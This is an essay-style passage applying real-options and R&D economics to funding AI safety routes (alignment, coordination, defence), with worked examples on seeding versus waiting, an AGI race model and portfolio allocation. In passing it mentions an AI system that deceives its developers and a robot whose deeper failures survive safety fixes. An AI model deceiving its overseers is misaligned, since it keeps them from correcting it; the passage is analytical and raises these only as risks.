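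Robert Pindyck took up the problem again in 1993 for projects whose cost is harder to predict than their payoff, with nuclear power plants as his main example. He separated two reasons why a cost may be unpredictable. Engineers may not know how difficult the job is and find out only by building, or the prices of labour and materials may change whether or not the firm builds.

Uncertainty about how difficult a project is makes starting early more attractive, because the first stage could reveal that the job is easier than it looked. A firm may therefore sensibly begin building a plant even if its expected cost exceeds its value. Uncertainty about prices makes waiting more attractive, since the firm can watch the market without spending anything.

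In AI safety, early work can resolve some uncertainties, while others resolve with time. Nobody will find out whether a sealed processor can resist a hostile state's engineers until somebody builds one and attacks it. But a funder can learn from the news whether the United States and China will want a treaty. Alignment involves both kinds of uncertainty, because researchers learn how a method fails by trying it, but the decisive tests have to wait for more capable models. A funder could reasonably hold back money for those tests while paying now for the people and methods needed to run them.

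### Seeding or waiting: a worked example

Suppose a funder can seed a route at a cost of *s* = 10. If the route proves viable, which has a chance of *p* = 0.2, the funder can then pay *K* = 100 to build it and receive a payoff of *V* = 400. If it doesn't, the funder stops. Seeding is worth

−*s* + *p*(*V* − *K*) = −10 + 0.2 × 300 = 50.

Committing the full 110 units at the start would lose 30 units on average (0.2 × 400 − 110 = −30), so the gain comes from being able to stop, as with the oil lease.

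The alternative is to spend nothing now and let events reveal whether the route is viable. The funder then pays *K* only if the answer is yes, but a late start finishes before the deadline only with chance *q*. Waiting is worth

*q* × *p*(*V* − *K*) = 60*q*.

Seeding is better when *s* is less than (1 − *q*) × *p*(*V* − *K*). With these numbers, that means 10 < 60(1 − *q*), so seeding is better if a late start has less than a five-in-six chance of being in time.

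This is a fairly low bar for seeding, but it depends heavily on the inputs. If the route has only a 10 per cent chance of being viable, seeding is better only when *q* is below two-thirds, and at 5 per cent only when it is below one-third. Below about 3 per cent, seeding loses money even if waiting has no chance of success. If *p* is 0.2 but the seed costs 30 instead of 10, the break-even value of *q* falls to one-half. Anyone who thinks seeding is obviously right is probably assuming that the seed is cheap and the route has a decent chance.

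The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Waiting reveals, free of charge, whether the route is viable.
- The late funder also knows whether there is still time, and keeps the 100 units if there isn't. A funder who had to guess would get 0.2 × (400*q* − 100) by waiting, and the break-even value of *q* would rise to seven-eighths.
- A late start skips the seed stage. If the late funder had to pay for it as well, but only on a viable route that could still finish, the break-even value would be about 0.86.
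- The payoff doesn't depend on what happens to the other routes. If there is a 50 per cent chance that another route will make this one unnecessary, and the funder will know before paying *K*, the effect is the same as halving *p*.
- Money later is worth as much as money now, and the 10 units have no better use.

The most important assumption is that a funder who waits learns for free whether the route is viable. If only seeding reveals viability, a funder who waits and then commits without knowing this gets *q*(0.2 × 400 − 100), which is negative, so it would do better to not invest and receive nothing. It could instead seed late, but that is worth at most 50*q*. Seeding now is worth 50, so it beats waiting for every *q* below 1, however late the deadline.

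Most real routes are somewhere in between. If outside events settle the question half the time and the late funder has to seed the route the other half, waiting is worth 55*q*, and seeding early is better when *q* is below 10/11. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest where other people's work or public events will answer the question soon.

#### Where the lead time enters

The example so far assumes that the seeded route always finishes in time, but in practice even an early start can be too late. Starting early changes the outcome only if the deadline falls after an early start would finish and before a late start would. If *w* is the probability of that, seeding is better than waiting when *s* is less than *w* × *p*(*V* − *K*), which in this example requires *w* to exceed one-sixth.

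The table applies this to a deadline equally likely to fall at any moment between year 4 and year 10, with a late start two years after the early one. The funder still avoids paying *K* when no time is left.

| Lead time | Early start finishes | Late start finishes | Chance that the deadline falls in between | Gain from seeding over waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Year 1 | Year 3 | 0 | −10 |
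| 4 years | Year 4 | Year 6 | 1/3 | +10 |
| 7 years | Year 7 | Year 9 | 1/3 | +10 |
| 9 years | Year 9 | Year 11 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 12 years | Year 12 | Year 14 | 0 | −10 |

Starting early is valuable for routes of intermediate length, which would finish around the time the deadline probably falls. A one-year project can wait, because it would be ready before any plausible deadline even if started late. A twelve-year project would miss the deadline either way, so early investment in it is wasted.

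A long lead time is a reason to start early only up to a point. Past that point, it is a reason to drop the route or find a faster version, so long lead times don't justify starting everything now. A binding treaty that takes 17 years may be too slow to be worth starting, while an emergency agreement with inspectors may be fast enough, even though both are forms of coordination.

The numbers in the table also depend on the length of the delay. If the funder could learn what it needs in six months, the chance of the deadline falling within the delay would be at most one-twelfth, and waiting would be better for every lead time. A plan to wait until next summer's test results is therefore much easier to defend than a plan to wait until the risks are clear, which has no end date.

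### Starting with the expensive measures

One argument for starting early comes from climate policy and doesn't depend on uncertainty. A common recommendation is to make the cheapest emissions cuts first and the more expensive ones later. Adrien Vogt-Schilb, Guy Meunier and Stéphane Hallegatte showed in 2018 that this order can be wrong when the cuts require long-lived equipment that takes time to build.

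Their planner has to keep total emissions within a limit at the lowest cost. Cutting emissions in a sector requires building clean capital, such as wind farms or railways, and building it faster costs more per unit. Suppose the yearly cost equals the square of the number of units built that year. Building ten units over ten years costs 10 × 1² = 10, while building the same ten in two years costs 2 × 5² = 50. A sector that needs a lot of new capital should therefore start early, even if other sectors offer cheaper cuts today.

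In one illustration, it may be better to spend $25 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide in public transport, where the capital is expensive, than $15 in a sector with cheaper options. The early spending avoids fewer tonnes now, but the equipment it buys keeps cutting emissions, and nobody has to build it in a rush later.

The lesson also applies to measures such as replacing insecure software or moving data centres to more secure chips, where much of the cost depends on how quickly the work is done. Judging safety work by what each dollar achieves this year will therefore undervalue slow measures.

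But the planner in the climate model knows that nearly every sector will have to be cleaned up eventually, and that cuts in different sectors add up towards a common limit. A safety funder can't count on either, because one route might make another unnecessary and a half-finished agreement may restrain nobody. The climate result is therefore a good argument about the order in which to take measures the world will certainly need, but a weaker one about speculative routes.

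### The case for waiting before passing laws

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Rinehart (2025) uses the option value of waiting to argue against hurried AI legislation.

He thinks the gap people commonly complain about between new technology and the law is often a reason for patience, because changing the rules for each innovation risks getting them wrong. Regulators hold a real option: they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A new rule should therefore bring enough benefit to make up for the flexibility they lose by adopting it. He mainly criticizes poorly designed state laws. He argues that companies often ask for legislation because they want certainty, but that hasty laws could leave everyone worse off than no laws would.

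Rinehart answers critics who say the risks are too high to wait by noting that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, along with consumer-protection powers, product recalls and the courts. He thinks the federal government, if anyone, should handle speculative risks, and that detecting existential risks is more important than preventing them.

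Rinehart's argument depends on the same three conditions as the canal. Uncertainty is clearly present, and irreversibility is partly present, because legislatures can repeal laws but seldom do so quickly. These two conditions give him a reasonable case against detailed rules for systems that nobody understands yet.

The condition about learning less clearly holds. Regulators do learn from the ordinary use of AI, for example when a hiring tool discriminates and somebody sues. They learn much less about accidents inside AI companies, because of the gap in federal reporting rules. A reporting rule would produce some of the evidence that Rinehart wants regulators to wait for. The rule is like the seed in the version of the example above where only seeding reveals the answer.

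Rinehart's argument leaves out the deadline. When harms unfold gradually and courts can remedy them, a regulator who acts two years late can still do most of the good, so *q* is close to 1 and waiting is often right. Recalls and lawsuits mainly operate after a product has caused trouble, so they work poorly against a catastrophe that nobody can compensate for. If the capacity to prevent such a catastrophe takes years to build, *q* is low.

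Even then, Rinehart's conclusion partly holds. McDonald and Siegel's result implies that an uncertain deadline lowers the hurdle for an irreversible commitment without removing it, so a sweeping law could still be premature. But the deadline weakens the case for delaying preparation. Rinehart's emphasis on detection also supports preparing early, because detecting a dangerous system requires trained staff, access and tested methods, which all take time to put in place. Winter and Bullock also rely on this distinction between building capacity and using it in their reply to those who would wait.

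### When a rival won't wait

Rinehart's regulator decides alone, and so does the firm in most of the models above. Competition makes waiting riskier, because someone else may take the opportunity first.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With chance *π* the system is safe and the leader collects its value *A*, apart from a share *S* that goes to the other country. With chance 1 − *π* the system is unsafe, and both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *C*. The payoffs are

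leader: (1 − *S*)*πA* − (1 − *π*)*C* − *I*

follower: *SπA* − (1 − *π*)*C*.

The catastrophe, *C*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), leading is better whenever *A* exceeds *I*/*π*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

If *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8 and *C* = 1,000, each country prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only above 262.5, and for the two countries together only above 512.5. Between 12.5 and 262.5, a range that Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries race towards an outcome that each expects to be bad. If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse, the top of this range rises to 2,512.5 but the bottom stays at 12.5, so the greater danger doesn't slow either country down.

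Mutual suspicion makes the race to deploy worse. If one country believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability only 0.6, it has an extra reason to go first, worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. In this example that exceeds the cost of deployment, so the country would rush to deploy even an AGI with no economic value to stop its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous.

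Tan uses real-options terms and models AGI's value with the same kind of random process as McDonald and Siegel. But he acknowledges that the process doesn't drive the result, which comes from comparing the two payoffs at deployment. He doesn't explicitly price the option to wait, leaving that to future research. So his conclusion that waiting has practically no value follows from his assumptions about the race, in particular that a country that holds back can't make its rival do the same, and that the rival's system is just as likely to fail.

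Unlike Tan's model, some others allow for restraint. Tan reports a 2025 finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way. He also cites a 2002 model by Helen Weeds in which rivals in a research race both delay if the uncertainty is great enough. So rivalry doesn't always destroy the value of waiting, and much depends on how completely the winner shuts out the loser.

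Tan's players decide when to deploy AGI, and more time for safety research makes their systems safer, so his result shouldn't be read as advice to fund safety work early. The race affects a safety funder indirectly. If developers won't delay when the evidence looks bad, the funder can't count on a pause to make up for a late start, which lowers *q* for every route.

The model also bears on which route to start. Tan argues that reliable monitoring can restore the value of waiting while both countries are far from deployment, because each can see that the other isn't about to win. Near the end, monitoring may reduce that value, since a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. He would therefore pair monitoring with an agreement to share the gains. In the example above, the follower would need about 49 per cent of AGI's value before the countries stopped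 deploying too early, which is a lot to ask of a likely winner. Verification tools that arrive during the final sprint could do harm, so if Tan is right, starting work on them late would harm this part of coordination more than just losing a few years of their use.

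## Is a small early investment enough to keep a route open?

Seeding did well in the worked example partly because the funder could usually expand a viable route later. Real funders often can't, because by then the experts may have taken other jobs, or a factory may take longer to build than the deadline allows. The alternative is to pay for the whole route at the start, before anyone knows whether it works. The US Air Force faced a similar choice with new aircraft in the 1950s, and economists at RAND, a research organisation that studied its programmes, worked out when cheap early trials were the better plan.

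### Test several designs, then choose

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) models competing projects that run side by side through the early, cheaper stages of development. Nelson published a fuller account in 1961 with the example of a new fighter aircraft, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines in detail.

The Air Force has several designs and doesn't know which is best. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft, and picks a good design if it has found one.

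| Prototypes | Chance that all are poor | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | 36% | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | 22% | $91 million | 46 months |
| Four at once | 13% | $96 million | 44 months |
| Up to three, one after another | 22% | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having to finish a poor design by 24 percentage points, which saves $12 million on average. A third saves only about $7 million, so it raises the total cost slightly, but it saves another four months. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

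Nelson thought the Air Force should use this strategy when it wants a large technical advance, when it is very unsure which design to pursue, and when a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. According to RAND's summary of the memorandum, early work must also be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially.

The model fits choices within a route better than choices between routes. A funder could pay three teams to build rival versions of a sealed processor for monitoring AI chips, let engineers attack all three and expand one that survives, since one working version is enough. Alignment, coordination and defence are less interchangeable, since a good vaccine programme does nothing about an AI system that deceives its developers. Success on one route therefore doesn't make the others redundant, which strengthens the case for working on several at once. Another difference is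 that the Air Force could count on finishing some kind of aircraft, whereas a safety funder might find that every early trial fails.

The hardest condition to meet is that early investment must reduce uncertainty. A wastewater pilot in ten cities shows a good deal about how a national network would perform. A prototype processor can show that the engineering works, but not whether the US and Chinese governments would accept it. A small alignment team can test its methods only on existing models, so its results may reveal little about later ones. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes managers who keep several approaches going until they can make a clear choice. In alignment, the evidence needed for that choice might not arrive until after the deadline.

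### What hurrying costs

Nelson compared one prototype with several built at the same time. Scherer points out that the Air Force could also build one, look at the results and start another only if the design proves poor. With up to three attempts, this is the cheapest and slowest plan in the table. It is better than building two at once only if each month of delay costs less than about $510,000.

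In a 1962 book, Merton Peck and Scherer listed ways to speed up a project, all of which cost money. Each person added to a team contributes less than the one before. Starting a stage before the previous one ends means doing without some of its lessons. Running approaches in parallel means paying for some that prove unnecessary. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed under a range of assumptions that each further cut in the expected time costs more than the last.

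Suppose researchers have ten approaches to a problem, and each costs one unit, takes one year and has a 20 per cent chance of working. Running all ten at once costs ten units and gives an 89 per cent chance of success within a year. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success gives the same overall chance for an average of 4.5 units, but takes 4.5 years on average and could take ten. Running two batches of five, the second only if the first fails, costs 6.6 units and takes 1.3 years on average. Using two batches instead of running the approaches one at a time therefore saves about three years for about two extra units, while running all ten at once saves only another four months and costs more than three further units.

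Hurrying also takes more extra investment when the desired chance of success is higher. Doing all the work at once takes about 1.4 times as much investment as spreading it over 25 periods for a 50 per cent chance of success, and about 4.3 times as much for a 99 per cent chance. Most people who worry about catastrophic AI risk want the higher chance.

Scherer later calculated that running trials in two rounds was much more profitable than running them all in one, even though researchers in his model learned nothing from failures except that they had failed. A third and fourth round added little. A funder with time for two rounds can therefore get most of the savings from running trials in sequence. If there is time for only one round, it has to include every approach worth trying.

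General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, disagreed, telling Scherer in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Even on Peck and Scherer's curve, very slow projects would be cheaper if they went faster, because a team that drags on still has to pay for its staff and buildings. A seed investment has the same problem. A team that costs two units a year looks cheap, but after a decade of waiting for the right moment it has cost 20.

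### Seed the route or pay for all of it?

Let *r* be the chance that a funder can expand a seeded, viable route in time. (It has nothing to do with the interest rate in the investment models.) The other letters keep their meanings, so the seed costs *s* = 10, the route is viable with chance *p*, the full effort costs *K* = 100 and success pays *V* = 400. Seeding is worth

−*s* + *r* × *p*(*V* − *K*),

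and paying for the full effort at the start, without a seed, is worth

*pV* − *K*.

If *p* is 0.2, full funding loses 20 units on average. Seeding is better for any *r*, since even a seed that nobody can expand loses 10 units. Seeding is also better than doing nothing when *r* is above one-sixth. If *p* is 0.5, full funding gains 100 units on average and seeding gains 150*r* − 10, so full funding is better when *r* is below about 0.73.

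| Chance that the route is viable | Full funding now | Seeding, *r* = 0.9 | Seeding, *r* = 0.5 | Seeding is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −20 | 44 | 20 | always |
| 0.3 | 20 | 71 | 35 | *r* is above 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 125 | 65 | *r* is above 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 220 | 206 | 110 | *r* is above 0.96 |

A funder who seeds avoids spending *K* on routes that turn out not to work. In return, the funder pays for the seed and loses the benefit of viable routes that can't grow in time. Seeding is better when

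(1 − *p*)*K* > *s* + (1 − *r*) × *p*(*V* − *K*).

At *p* = 0.5, the left side is 50 and the seed costs 10, so the funder can lose up to 40 through failures to expand and still break even. Above *p* = 0.9, the seed costs more than it could save. A stockpile of masks is close to this case, because people already know that masks filter particles and that factories can't make billions of them quickly. Seeding a stockpile therefore makes little sense, and the useful question is how many masks to buy.

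Higher stakes weaken the case for seeding. If *p* stays at 0.2 but *V* rises from 400 to 1,000, full funding gains 100 units, so seeding is better only when *r* is above 0.61. With *V* at 4,000, the threshold is 0.91. Someone who thinks a working route could prevent an enormous catastrophe should therefore be less satisfied with seeding, unless expansion is nearly certain to succeed. This is awkward for the common position in AI safety that the stakes are enormous and small grants will keep the options open. The best defence of that position is that budgets are limited. Three full efforts cost 300 units, and a funder with 100 can pay for one of them or seed all three and keep 70 in reserve.

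The formulas leave out two other complications. A late expansion is usually rushed, so by Scherer's reasoning it costs more. If *K* is 100 for an early start but 150 for a rushed one, the threshold at *p* = 0.5 rises from 0.73 to 0.88. However, a route that gets full funding today may still miss the deadline. If it has only an 80 per cent chance of finishing in time, full funding gains 60 units instead of 100, and the threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.47.

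The size of the seed also matters. Suppose that at *p* = 0.5 a seed of 10 units gives *r* = 0.5, while a seed of 25 pays for trained staff and a signed factory contract and gives *r* = 0.8. The larger seed is worth 95 units and the smaller one 65. An extra unit of seeding is worth spending if it raises *r* by more than 1/(*p*(*V* − *K*)), which here is less than one percentage point. The advantage of seeding over waiting depends on how much the seed improves the odds of finishing in time compared with starting from nothing. A grant that pays for a few papers and leaves the later work just as slow may not improve those odds at all.

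### What makes a route hard to expand

Expanding a route usually takes people, know-how, official consent and physical capacity all at once. If a funder has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each, *r* is only about 0.41. The chances probably aren't independent, since a frightening incident can bring money, recruits and political permission in the same month. That raises *r* above 0.41, but only in futures where such an incident happens and leaves time to respond.

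#### People

Experts train other experts, so the number of experts limits how fast a field can grow. Suppose each experienced person can train two newcomers a year, so that the field triples annually. Verification, with about 50 people, would then need a little over four years to reach 5,000. Doubling the field to 100 today would save less than eight months, and starting with 500 would save about two years. The growth rate is invented, but at other plausible rates, adding a handful of specialists would still save months, and an early investment would have to be fairly large to save years.

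Verification can recruit chip engineers and arms inspectors, who already know much of what the work requires. Alignment can recruit from a large pool of machine-learning researchers, but fewer people can direct them. Defence is easiest to staff, because public-health laboratories and security firms already employ people with most of the skills it needs.

#### Lost skills

Knowledge can disappear when a programme closes. In the 2000s the US government set out to refurbish its W76 nuclear warheads and found that it no longer knew how to make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank, which it had once made routinely. Officials had kept few records, and nearly everyone who had worked on the process had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

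A safety route that a funder seeds and then neglects for several years could lose its expertise in the same way, especially if only a few people hold the knowledge. A draft treaty can be set aside fairly safely, but experience in attacking prototype processors is easily lost. In alignment, skills have so far moved between employers rather than disappeared. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, for example, Jan Leike went to Anthropic and continued similar work there. Keeping skills this way depends on another employer being willing to pay for the work.

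#### Trust between governments

Coordination needs more trust than the other routes do, and money can't buy trust at short notice. The 1963 test ban, which negotiators finished quickly after years of earlier talks, is evidence that a small early investment can work. A few million dollars a year for meetings between American and Chinese scientists may be the best value for money on any of the three routes.

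Trust can also fall before an early investment matures. If the United States spent several years trying to gain a decisive lead in AI, Chinese officials would have good reason to see a later American offer of mutual limits as a trick. For a funder of coordination, *r* therefore depends heavily on other people's decisions, and a larger early investment won't protect it much. Alignment needs little trust between governments, and most defensive measures need only domestic consent.

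#### Factories and computing power

Governments sometimes pay companies to keep factories ready for an emergency, which is an early investment meant to keep an option open. In 2012 the US government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. When the pandemic came, workers there contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine, and production stopped in April 2021 for more than three months. The plant was in place, but it had little experience making vaccines at that scale. A reserve factory probably has to produce something regularly to stay useful.

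Verification has a similar bottleneck in the supply of secure chips, and alignment has one in computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the share of computing power it was promised, and an outside team that succeeds with small models has even less claim on a company's data centres. A funder could raise *r* by agreeing on access with a company in advance, though the company could break that promise too.

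On this evidence, a small early investment is most likely to be enough for detection networks, treaty drafts and contacts between governments, and least likely to be enough for masks, vaccine plants and secure chips. Alignment is somewhere in between. Its value of *r* would rise sharply if AI systems could do most of the research, because expansion would then mainly mean buying computing power.

### Can a funder drop a seed?

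The formula also assumes that a funder stops when a route proves unviable and loses only the 10 units. Suppose instead that the failed team carries on for six more years at 5 units a year. With *p* = 0.2, the route fails four times in five, so the extra years cost 24 units on average. This lowers the value of seeding from 50 units to 26 when *r* = 1, and from 20 to −4 when *r* = 0.5.

People debating AI safety research on a public forum have disagreed about whether research programmes are easier to stop than to start. One side argues that stopping is much easier, so people who are unsure of the work's value should keep it going. The other side answers that the opposite is often true, because an activity can be very hard to stop once people earn a living from it, especially if nobody outside the field can judge whether the work is any good.

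These claims are compatible, because a programme can be hard to close and also hard to rebuild after it closes. The difficulty of rebuilding lowers *r* for any route that starts from nothing, which is a reason to keep a team together. The difficulty of closing makes each failed early investment more expensive. Closing is hardest in alignment, where experts disagree about what progress looks like, so an outsider can hardly tell a failing programme from a slow one. It is easiest in detection, where an official can count how many outbreaks a network caught and how early.

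OpenAI's decision to dissolve its team after ten months shows that stopping can be easy, but the company didn't stop because the research had failed. A funder can therefore lose good programmes for unrelated reasons and keep bad ones because nobody can prove that they are bad. Fixed-term grants help with the bad ones because the grants end without anyone having to decide. It also helps to write down at the start which result would count as failure, and to have someone whose salary doesn't depend on the answer judge it.

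*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends steady support for domestic AI research and training because research programmes take years to mature, and starting and stopping them as forecasts shift is costly. This is a reasonable argument for funding broad skills that many employers can use. It is weaker for a single speculative technique, because the main advantage of seeding one is the option to stop funding it later.

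Some effects of an early investment remain after the money stops. IESE, a Spanish business school, notes that experiments need some commitment, which closes off other paths. In online groceries, Webvan built its own integrated business while Peapod worked through existing supermarkets, and Webvan had spent millions of dollars by the time it failed. A seeded verification programme involves similar choices. If its engineers spend three years on a device for one maker's chips, a treaty may end up covering what that device can measure.

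Published research is hard to take back, and critics argue that some safety research can do harm. They give the example of a household robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody will buy it, so its maker needs safety research to sell it. If the research removes the obvious failures but leaves a deeper one, it brings a dangerous machine to market sooner. This objection is strongest if AI systems look safe until a sudden jump in ability. If failures grow gradually, partial progress makes each one less harmful. The concern also matters less for research that companies would have done anyway, because the funder then changed little. The objection means that a failed early investment can do harm beyond the lost grant money, though it isn't a good reason to avoid alignment work altogether.

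### What would trigger the larger investment?

Even when a route is ready to grow, somebody has to notice that it is time to expand and fund the expansion, and if that takes too long, seeding can become a bad plan. Suppose that, after a warning sign, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 12 to 48 months later, and that expanding the route takes 18 months. A funder who decides immediately has *r* = 0.83. One who takes six months has *r* = 0.67, and one who takes 20 months, as long as the EU took to ratify the AI convention, has *r* = 0.28. At *p* = 0.5 the threshold was 0.73, which here leaves less than four months to decide. A foundation that can decide within weeks should therefore seed this route, while a government that needs a year should fund the full effort from the start.

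Strategists who compare plans for governing AI often describe the future using four variables. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make capable systems reliably do what people intend. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will transform the economy. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating little of the economy to automating nearly all of it. The offence–defence balance is how much easier AI makes it to cause destruction than to prevent it. New evidence about each variable would favour a different investment.

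| Variable | Possible warning sign | What to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | Methods that worked on one generation of models fail on the next | Alignment if the failures look fixable, coordination if they don't |
| Timelines | Forecasts shorten by several years | Measures that finish quickly, such as stockpiles and inspections |
| Takeoff speed | AI systems do a fast-rising share of AI research | Any route that has passed its early tests, since there may be no time for more |
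| Offence–defence balance | Attackers gain more than defenders from the same models | Defence if the gap looks temporary, coordination if it looks lasting |

The variables need to be considered together. If alignment looks nearly impossible and AI is five years from transforming the economy, spending heavily on an international halt makes sense. If that transformation is 30 years away, researchers may find a safer way to build AI, and a campaign for a halt now could use up political support long before the decisive years. Acting on a sign that countries will coordinate can also do harm if only some of them do, because a halt that slows only the most careful developers could be worse than no halt.

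Sarma and colleagues compare the risks of preparing too little and too much. With too little preparation, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, governments could improvise bad rules, and a country could lose ground to better-organised rivals. If AI arrives late, the cost of early preparation seems small, since trained staff and testing laboratories are useful anyway. But preparation also takes money from present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent. Sarma and colleagues also warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending.

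That warning applies to the calculations above, where a large enough *V* makes full funding look right for every route. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that pay off across many futures, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. They also concede that many of these preparations wouldn't mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. According to their report, language models did most of the drafting, while researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised. Readers can fairly easily check its arguments for themselves, but its overall judgements deserve a little less weight than if experienced officials had written them.

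The report's recommendations on triggers are in some tension. It asks decision-makers to set concrete ones, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Yet it advises against treating these indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what they mean when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

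Sarma and colleagues describe one such test, MMLU, which covers expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. When researchers introduced it in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86 per cent, though its training data may have contained some of the questions. A foundation that had chosen MMLU as its trip wire would have had to act by 2023, even though that result is little evidence of whether alignment is hard or whether China would sign a treaty.

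The share of AI research that AI performs is a more useful indicator, because a rapid rise would make sudden jumps in ability more plausible. But AI companies hold the best data, and their researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. The share might also need to rise just to keep progress at its current pace. A funder who checked it once a year could miss most of a rapid rise, and Sarma and colleagues also think annual reviews are too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

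A funder can get some of the speed of a trip wire without basing the whole decision on a test score. The trigger could automatically release a small part of the follow-on money, say 15 of the 100 units, for hiring and reserving factory space, while a committee takes six months to decide on the rest. If work during those six months counts towards the 18 months that expansion takes, *r* stays at 0.83 instead of falling to 0.67. At *p* = 0.5, that is worth 25 units on average, and a false alarm wastes at most 15.

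## Does spreading money across routes starve the best one?

Seed funding for other routes takes money from the route that the funder thinks most likely to work. A donor who wants to do the most good should give each dollar to whichever route gains most from it, and one route will nearly always gain more than the others. A dollar given to the second-best route for variety therefore buys less safety than it could have. Spreading money thinly may even buy no safety, if alignment, coordination and defence each get too little to be effective.

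Economists made this case about charity long before anyone applied it to AI. Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, imagines a donor who plans to give to CARE, an anti-poverty charity, and then to the American Cancer Society. A stranger's gift to CARE would give the donor no reason to skip CARE and fund cancer research instead, so the donor's own first gift is no reason to switch either. Landsburg suspects that people who divide their gifts often want to feel good more than to help.

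*The one charity theorem*, an informal proof, puts the argument into mathematics. If a gift is small compared with what the charities already spend, its benefit is roughly

*g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + …,

where *x*₁ is the amount that goes to the first charity and *g*₁ is the good that its next dollar does. The sum is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the largest *g*. Doubt about the *g*'s doesn't change this, since the donor can only act on a best guess for each.

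Some donors split their gifts to be fairly sure of achieving something. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people should reject this caution when other people's welfare is at stake, and should maximise the expected benefit. He accepts that there can be good reasons to support several charities, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions.

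Versions of this argument also appear in AI safety. Convergence Analysis would let actors commit fully to one theory of victory when few steps would advance several theories at once. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that political groups have to place bets because no single organisation can cover the whole portfolio.

Either half of the objection can be right about a particular grant, but they can't both be right about the same one. The theorem applies only when benefits rise smoothly with spending, so that the effect of the last dollar predicts the effect of the next. With a minimum effective scale, benefits jump, so a route just below that scale can look worthless judged by its last dollar and still be an excellent use of the next million.

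### How the routes combine

Suppose there are two routes, A and B, and that a route which receives *x* units of money succeeds with chance

*a*(1 − e^−*x*).

Here *a* is the chance that the route can work, however much anyone spends. The bracket is the share of that chance the funder secures, which is 63 per cent with one unit of money, 86 per cent with two and 95 per cent with three. Route A, the favourite, has *a* = 0.5, and route B has *a* = 0.3. The funder has three units to spend. The table gives the chance of a safe outcome under different assumptions about how the routes combine.

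| Assumption | All 3 units to A | 2 to A, 1 to B | 1.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | 47.5% | 54.0% | 53.1% |
| Either is enough, but B can work only if A can | 47.5% | 45.8% | 44.0% |
| The world needs both | 0% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| Either is enough, but a route achieves nothing on less than 2.5 units | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row the routes are independent, and splitting the money gives the best chance of success even though A is clearly better. The first unit in A cuts the chance that everything fails by 32 per cent, the second cuts what is left by 17 per cent, and the third by only 8 per cent. The first unit in B cuts it by 19 per cent. So the best order is one unit to A, one to B and then another to A. This doesn't depend on caution, since the funder is only trying to make success as likely as possible.

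If the funder can divide the units freely, A should get more than B by

ln[(odds that A can work) ÷ (odds that B can work)],

where the odds are *a*/(1 − *a*). That is ln(1 ÷ 0.43), or about 0.85 units. A funder with less than 0.85 units should therefore give everything to A, just as the one charity theorem implies. A funder with three should give A 64 per cent, and one with ten should give it only 54 per cent. Concentration suits small budgets, and large ones should drift towards balance.

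#### Why certainty favours concentration

Suppose instead that both routes can definitely work, so that *a* = 1 for each. The chance that both fail is e^−*x* × e^−*y* = e^−(*x*+*y*), where *y* is the amount spent on B. This depends only on the total spent, so spreading the money gains nothing. If each unit spent on A also has twice the effect, the chance becomes e^−(2*x*+*y*), and every unit moved to B makes failure more likely. Spending three units on A leaves a 0.2 per cent chance of failure, while splitting them equally leaves 1.1 per cent.

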